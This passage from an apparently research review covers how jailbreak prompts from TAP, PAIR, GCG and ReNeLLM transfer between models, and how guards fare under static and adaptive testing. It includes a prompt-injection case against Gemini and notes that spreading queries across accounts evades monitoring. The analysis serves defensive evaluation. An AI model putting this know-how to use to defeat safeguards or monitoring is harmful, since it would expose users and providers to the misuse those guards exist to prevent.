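| Average of 29 models | 60.0% | 55.3% | 47.5% | 23.9% |

Prompts written for GPT-4 did better on average than prompts that TAP wrote for each model individually. This is likely because Mazeika and colleagues, to save money, replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, a weaker judge, in the direct runs. Changing the judge can greatly affect TAP's results, so these results are not evidence that transfer beats a direct search when both use the same judge.

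The 81.9% figure for GPT-4 Turbo may not be a transfer result. HarmBench gives the source as GPT-4 without specifying the version, and the rate is the highest on any OpenAI model. If GPT-4 Turbo was the source, the figure is TAP's success rate on its original target.

The plain requests serve as a control, which the TAP and PAIR transfer tests lack. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, complied with 83% of the plain requests and 88.4% of the requests with transferred prompts, so the prompts added little. On the June version of GPT-4, the prompts raised the rate much more, from 10% to 66.8%.

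On Claude 1, the transferred prompts succeeded less often than plain requests with no attack. The gap is clearest on HarmBench's contextual requests, which come with a supporting passage of text. Plain requests succeeded 16% of the time there, and transferred TAP prompts succeeded 6.1% of the time. The transferred prompts may have made the requests easier to detect as attacks, either for the model or for Anthropic's filters.

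### Transfer between weak and strong models

The clearest recent measurements of uneven transfer come from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao (2026) built attacks from text and images for 500 harmful questions, then tried the finished attacks on two other models. Their search uses a tree of general strategies, whereas TAP's tree consists of individual prompts.

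| Source | On DeepSeek-VL | On Qwen2.5-VL | On GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-VL | 98.6% | 91.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.6% | 98.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 97.8% | 87.6% |

Attacks built on GPT-4o, the most resistant of the three, worked almost every time on the two weaker models. Attacks built on either weaker model worked on the other but mostly failed on GPT-4o. DeepSeek-VL complied with only 2% of the questions when asked them plainly, so it was not simply answering everything.

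Each of these rates corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 500, which suggests that the rates include attacks that failed on the source model. If so, attacks that had failed on GPT-4o succeeded on DeepSeek-VL for at least 56 questions (494 successes compared with 438). *SoK* describes this pattern.

Li and colleagues also tested whether strategies transfer when finished attacks do not. They had their system use strategies from a weaker model's tree to write new attacks for GPT-4o. The success rate rose from 18.8% to 81.6% with strategies from DeepSeek-VL, and from 29.4% to 82.8% with those from Qwen2.5-VL. A search from scratch on GPT-4o reached 87.6%.

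These runs are new searches that start from known strategies rather than transfer tests. The system could revise each attack up to five times after seeing GPT-4o's response, whereas the finished attacks were fixed. Li and colleagues did not test strategies from elsewhere with the same number of revisions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the strategies and how much from the extra attempts. The results still illustrate why failed transfer is weak evidence of safety. GPT-4o resisted about four-fifths of the finished attacks from DeepSeek-VL, but only about one-fifth of the new attacks based on the same strategies.

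Prompts do not always transfer from strong models to weak ones. MML, another attack in the *TreeTeaming* experiments, succeeded 97.8% of the time on GPT-4o and never on DeepSeek-VL. It requires the target to interpret an altered image, and Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that the weaker models cannot do this. A score of zero can therefore mean that a model is too limited to follow the attack.

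*ICON* (2026) reports similarly high rates for an attack that uses conversations. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 4.5, 95.9% also worked on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4. Of those that worked on GPT-4o, 67.9% also worked on Qwen-max. The first two rates fit the idea that attacks that work on a newer, harder model also work on older ones.

### Why prompts transfer

Chao and colleagues argue that readable prompts transfer because they exploit weaknesses that models share through similar training. *ICON* similarly attributes transfer to a tendency to defer to apparent authority, which it regards as common to many models. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that GCG's strings transfer poorly because they have no natural meaning. The transfer rates from Vicuna to the eight new targets fit this explanation. TAP's prompts succeeded in 25% of attempts, PAIR's in 16% and GCG's in 3.5%. Meaning therefore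 seems to help, but strings without it can also transfer when an attacker tunes them on several models, as GCG's 46% in HarmBench shows.

Shared training data alone is a poor explanation for why prompts found on one model work on another. The version of Vicuna in these tests is a fine-tuned Llama-2 model, so it learned from the same original text as Llama-2-7B, yet none of the 146 prompts from Vicuna worked on Llama-2-7B. The two models differ in their later training, and Meta's safety training evidently mattered more than what they had in common.

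The effect of the source model's difficulty is harder to assess, because the harder sources in the TAP experiment and several of the targets were all OpenAI models. The table therefore separates the targets into two groups by developer and combines TAP's results within each group.

| Source | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | PaLM-2, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 56 of 90 (62%) | 45 of 135 (33%) |
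| Vicuna-13B | 31 of 98 (32%) | 43 of 147 (29%) |

Prompts found on GPT-4 were about twice as likely as prompts found on Vicuna to work on OpenAI's other models, but barely more likely to work on models from Google and Anthropic. The similarity between OpenAI's models explains this better than the difficulty of jailbreaking GPT-4 does, because stronger prompts from a harder model should have had an advantage on both groups. For PAIR, prompts found on GPT-4 also had an advantage on the Google and Anthropic models, 34% to 18%, though PAIR had succeeded on fewer and probably easier requests on GPT-4.

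Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested how similarity between models affects transfer, on a much larger scale. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model. A prompt's strength on a model was its average StrongREJECT score over the ten responses. A prompt counted as successful on a model if its best response scored at least 0.5.

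To measure how alike two models are, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. For every prompt, they found the 100 others whose representations were closest to it in each model, and then compared the two sets of pairs:

similarity = pairs found in both models ÷ pairs found in either model

If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity would be 50 ÷ 150, or one-third. The prompts were harmless so that the measure would not just reflect similar refusals.

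The researchers then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured the probability that a prompt that worked on the target model had scored higher on the source model than one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Prediction was never poor between highly similar models, and it was sometimes good between dissimilar ones. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

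This correlation could have other causes, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. The two models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks found on the imitating model worked more often on the model it imitated. This is the strongest evidence that shared representations contribute to transfer, although it covers only three pairs of open models.

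TAP's transfer rate between GPT-4 and Vicuna, however, was 64% in one direction and 14% in the other. The similarity between the two models cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions, so any explanation has to include the target's own resistance. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so their main result does not address the difference.

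*JailBound* (2026) tested transfer with newer models, using prompts tuned on Qwen2.5-14B against other open models. Averaged over two ways of choosing the prompts, the transfer rate was about 48% on ten other Qwen models and 35% on four Llama models. This fits the idea that related models share weaknesses, but the rates for the two families overlapped a lot. The rate on the smallest Llama model was 50%, higher than on four of the five other Qwen2.5 models.

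*JailBound* also suggests that the prompts tuned most heavily to the source model may transfer less well because they fit its peculiarities. This seems to contradict Angell and colleagues, who found that prompts that were stronger on the source were more likely to transfer. The prompts' origins may explain the difference. Angell and colleagues' main test used a fixed set that nobody had tuned to the source, so a high score there probably reflected a weakness that other models share. A search that optimises against one model can also raise its score by exploiting flaws that only that model has. GCG is an extreme case. It broke 98% of the requests on Vicuna, but in Mehrotra and colleagues' test its prompts from Vicuna never worked on any version of GPT-4.

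## What the tests show about guarded models

Many companies put guards around a model, such as filters that screen the user's prompt or the model's answer. In published tests, a single guard often slowed a jailbreak search without stopping it. With a guard on GPT-4o, TAP still succeeded on 96% of the requests but needed about three times as many queries. Combinations of guards have done much better, but mostly against attacks that do not adapt to them.

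### Static and adaptive tests

A static test takes prompts that worked on the unguarded model and sends them to the same model with a guard, which makes it a transfer test. An adaptive test runs the whole search against the guarded system, so the attacker can try another prompt when the guard blocks an answer.

A static test can make a guard look stronger than it is. Suppose a search breaks 80% of requests on an unguarded model, and a guard blocks half of all jailbreaks at random. If the static test sends one prompt per request, the success rate falls to 40%. In an adaptive test, the search continues after a blocked answer. It needs two jailbreaks per request on average instead of one, but with enough queries the success rate returns to almost 80%.

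If a guard blocks each jailbreak independently with probability c, an attacker needs an average of 1 ÷ (1 − c) jailbreaks to get one through. That is two for a guard that blocks half of them and 100 for a guard that blocks 99%.

### PAIR's static tests

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR's prompts against two defences in the 2024 revision of their paper. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and bases its answer on how the model responds to most of them. A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability.

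| Target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The filter did little against PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, as one would expect, since PAIR's prompts are readable. It cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%.

PAIR's large drop on GPT-3.5 is harder to explain, because the filter checks only the prompt. PAIR may have written less natural prompts for that model, or some prompts may have failed when the researchers resent them, regardless of the filter. The rates without a defence come from the original search, so they do not show how many prompts would have worked twice.

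These results are now mainly of historical interest. PAIR could use up to 90 queries per request to find a prompt for the undefended model, but it could not revise that prompt for the defended one, so the results do not estimate how well PAIR could do against either defence.

### The same defences under both kinds of test

The most direct comparison of static and adaptive testing comes from a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads for its user. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted TAP to this task at Google DeepMind. They hid text in a calendar invitation to try to make Gemini 2.0 leak the user's passport number. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best text from the search succeeded. Without a defence, it succeeded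 in 100% of them.

| Defence | Static TAP | Adaptive TAP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after untrusted text | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Model reviews its own answer | 18.0% | 26.0% |
| Classifier comparing answer with untrusted text | 37.6% | 10.8% |
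| Classifier comparing answer with user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive search did better than the static test against six of the eight defences. The static test correctly identified the two strongest defences, but it understated the success rate against the warning by a factor of nine.

The adaptive search did worse than the static prompts against the perplexity filter and one of the classifiers. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the search poor feedback without making the system any safer. An attacker could still use the static prompts, so the filter offered almost no protection. Testers should therefore run both tests and report the higher success rate.

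Google DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When TAP searched against Gemini 2.5 directly, it succeeded in 53.6% of test conversations involving email and 94.6% involving a calendar. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar. The fixed set covered other tools, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Shi and colleagues write that the fixed-set result alone would have misled them. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success in the calendar test to 6.2%.

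Other researchers have found similar gaps between static and adaptive tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best attack on each defence succeeded on average 21.7% of the time in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks, some of them by people, to fully or substantially break 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

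### TAP and PAIR against Llama Guard

Mehrotra and colleagues ran adaptive tests with the original Llama Guard screening the targets' answers. The table shows six of their nine targets, with results for the unguarded model in brackets.

| Target | TAP success | TAP mean queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 84% (90%) | 27.2 (28.8) | 39% (60%) | 14.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% (84%) | 33.9 (22.5) | 22% (44%) | 15.3 |
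| GPT-4o | 96% (94%) | 50.0 (16.2) | 76% (78%) | 40.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 78% (98%) | 28.1 (16.2) | 48% (86%) | 12.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 90% (96%) | 15.0 (12.4) | 68% (81%) | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44% (60%) | 107.9 (116.2) | 48% (24%) | 50.8 |

Except on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, PAIR's query counts seem to leave out failed searches, so they are not comparable with TAP's.

On GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, the guard increased the number of queries TAP used more than it lowered TAP's success rate. On GPT-4o, the success rate did not fall, but the mean number of queries tripled, roughly as one would expect if the guard blocked two-thirds of jailbreaks. A static test of such a guard would have shown a success rate of about 31%, making GPT-4o look well protected. On GPT-4 Turbo, the mean number of queries rose by half, while the success rate fell by only four points.

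The guard did more to protect PaLM-2, where TAP succeeded on ten fewer of the 50 requests and used more queries. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP used slightly fewer queries on average, but its success rate also fell, so the expected number of queries per success rose from 194 to 245.

The guard cannot account for all of the differences. A guard that only replaces answers with refusals should not make a model easier to jailbreak, yet PAIR's success rate on Claude 3 Opus doubled. Chance or a change in the model or its settings between the two experiments could explain part of this. PAIR's lead over TAP on the guarded Claude model is only two requests, and TAP's drop on GPT-4 is only three.

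Judging errors are also a greater concern in these tests. A guard removes the most obvious jailbreaks, so a larger share of the answers that reach the judge are borderline. Some of the successes on guarded models may therefore be harmless answers that the guard correctly let through but GPT-4, the judge, wrongly scored as jailbreaks.

### CASCADE's tests of combined defences

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) is a broader, more recent evaluation of 19 attacks and 15 defences. Luo and Han first ran the attacks on six undefended models, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests and the HarmBench judge, and chose five attacks to represent the rest. They then discarded defences that made answers to ordinary questions much worse, tested the others against the five attacks, and combined the best.

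Four first-stage attacks use a language model to write prompts. With 80 queries per request, ReNeLLM had an average success rate of 76.2%, a persuasion attack 51.5%, GPTFuzzer (which mutates existing jailbreaks) 49.2% and TAP 45.5%. Plain requests, repeated 80 times, averaged 36.8%. On Vicuna, plain requests reached 98% and TAP only 75%. This comparison is unfair to TAP because it seems to have had only one prompt scored per request.

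Of these four attacks, only ReNeLLM was also tested against defences. The table shows its success rates on two older models, both averaged over runs of 20 queries and for all 80 queries together.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B, 20 queries | Vicuna-7B, 80 queries | GPT-3.5, 20 queries | GPT-3.5, 80 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.8% | 91% | 63.3% | 95% |
| WildGuard, screening prompts | 25.0% | 60% | 37.3% | 72% |
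| Llama Guard 3, screening answers | 16.0% | 39% | 15.3% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, screening answers | 3.8% | 11% | 2.5% | 9% |
| Both of these and GuardReasoner, screening answers | 1.0% | 4% | 0.8% | 2% |

Guards increase the number of queries an attacker needs. With WildGuard screening prompts for Vicuna, ReNeLLM needed 80 queries to match the success rate it reached with 20 on the unguarded model. Llama Guard 3 had a larger effect, since 80 queries against it had a lower success rate than 20 without it. With all three guards on Vicuna, going from 20 to 80 queries quadrupled the number of successes, so the success rate showed no sign of levelling off at 80.

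Luo and Han also tested newer models on the 200 HarmBench requests. Their strongest recommended combination screens prompts, adds a safety reminder and screens answers. It reduced ReNeLLM's success rate from 52% to zero on GPT-5.4 mini and from 92% to zero on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though zero successes on 200 requests is still compatible with a true rate of almost 2%. The lightest recommended combination, which uses two guards to screen prompts, lowered the rates to 21.5% and 57%. The strongest combination also rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.2% for the lightest.

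The evaluation provides less evidence about adaptive attackers, because four of the five attacks in the defence tests use fixed strings or templates, and TAP was not among the five. Luo and Han acknowledge that they chose attacks for their success on undefended models and may have missed some that target particular defences.

### Unequal budgets in CASCADE

CASCADE gives attacks of the same kind equal query budgets, but the budgets differ between kinds. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the plain request with the same number of queries.

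| Kind of attack | Queries per request | Best attack | Plain request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Templates that set a style of answer | 5 | 49.5% | 22.7% |
| Templates that assign a persona | 5 | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Strings tuned on open models | 15 | 59.2% | 30.0% |
| Templates that disguise the request | 36 | 92.5% | 34.3% |
| Attacks driven by a language model | 80 | 76.2% | 36.8% |

Extra attempts alone raised the success rate of plain requests by 14 percentage points. ReNeLLM reached 76.2% with 80 queries and the best tuned string reached 59.2% with 15, so ReNeLLM might not do better with the same number of queries. The best disguise template beat ReNeLLM with fewer than half as many queries, so a larger budget cannot explain the template's lead.

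The same problem affects the defence scores. For each defence, Luo and Han calculate the percentage by which it reduces each attack's success rate, then average the five percentages. It is easier for a guard to stop an attack that makes five attempts than one that makes 80, but both results count equally in the average.

Llama Guard 3 reduced the attack success rate by 67% on average, yet the best disguise template still succeeded on 97% of requests to both Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An attacker who knew this would choose that template, so the highest success rate under a defence is more informative than the average reduction.

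### Expert time, rate limits and account monitoring

Tests of commercial systems suggest that safeguards have become harder to defeat, though the published results measure expert time rather than queries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

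The improvement varies by company. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. He attributed the gains mainly to effort and investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. These times cannot be converted into tree-search query counts, because a human expert may spend hours planning and send few prompts.

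Rate limits and account monitoring should make extra queries harder to send, but the main tests in this section did not measure their effect. Shi and colleagues deliberately assumed that neither would restrict the attacker. TAP used 2,160 queries to find its best text in each of the two Gemini 2.5 tests.

Monitoring could matter even when a guard leaves the success rate unchanged, because the guard may increase the number of queries an attack needs. Llama Guard did not reduce TAP's success rate on GPT-4o, but TAP's average rose from roughly 16 queries to roughly 50. If each query had an independent 1% chance of getting the account blocked, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance of a block within n queries would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 15% for 16 queries and 39% for 50.

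An attacker who spreads a search over several accounts reduces the risk to each one. AISI recommends that developers screen individual exchanges and also look for suspicious patterns across traffic.

Monitoring also complicates the tests. Luo and Han note that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after repeated violations, so later requests in a test can face a stronger defence than earlier ones. They avoided the most advanced commercial models partly for this reason, and partly because the attacks almost never succeeded on those models in pilot runs, leaving too few jailbreaks to measure an added guard's effect. They suggest that future tests use companies' own red-teaming programmes, where researchers may be able to control the safety settings.
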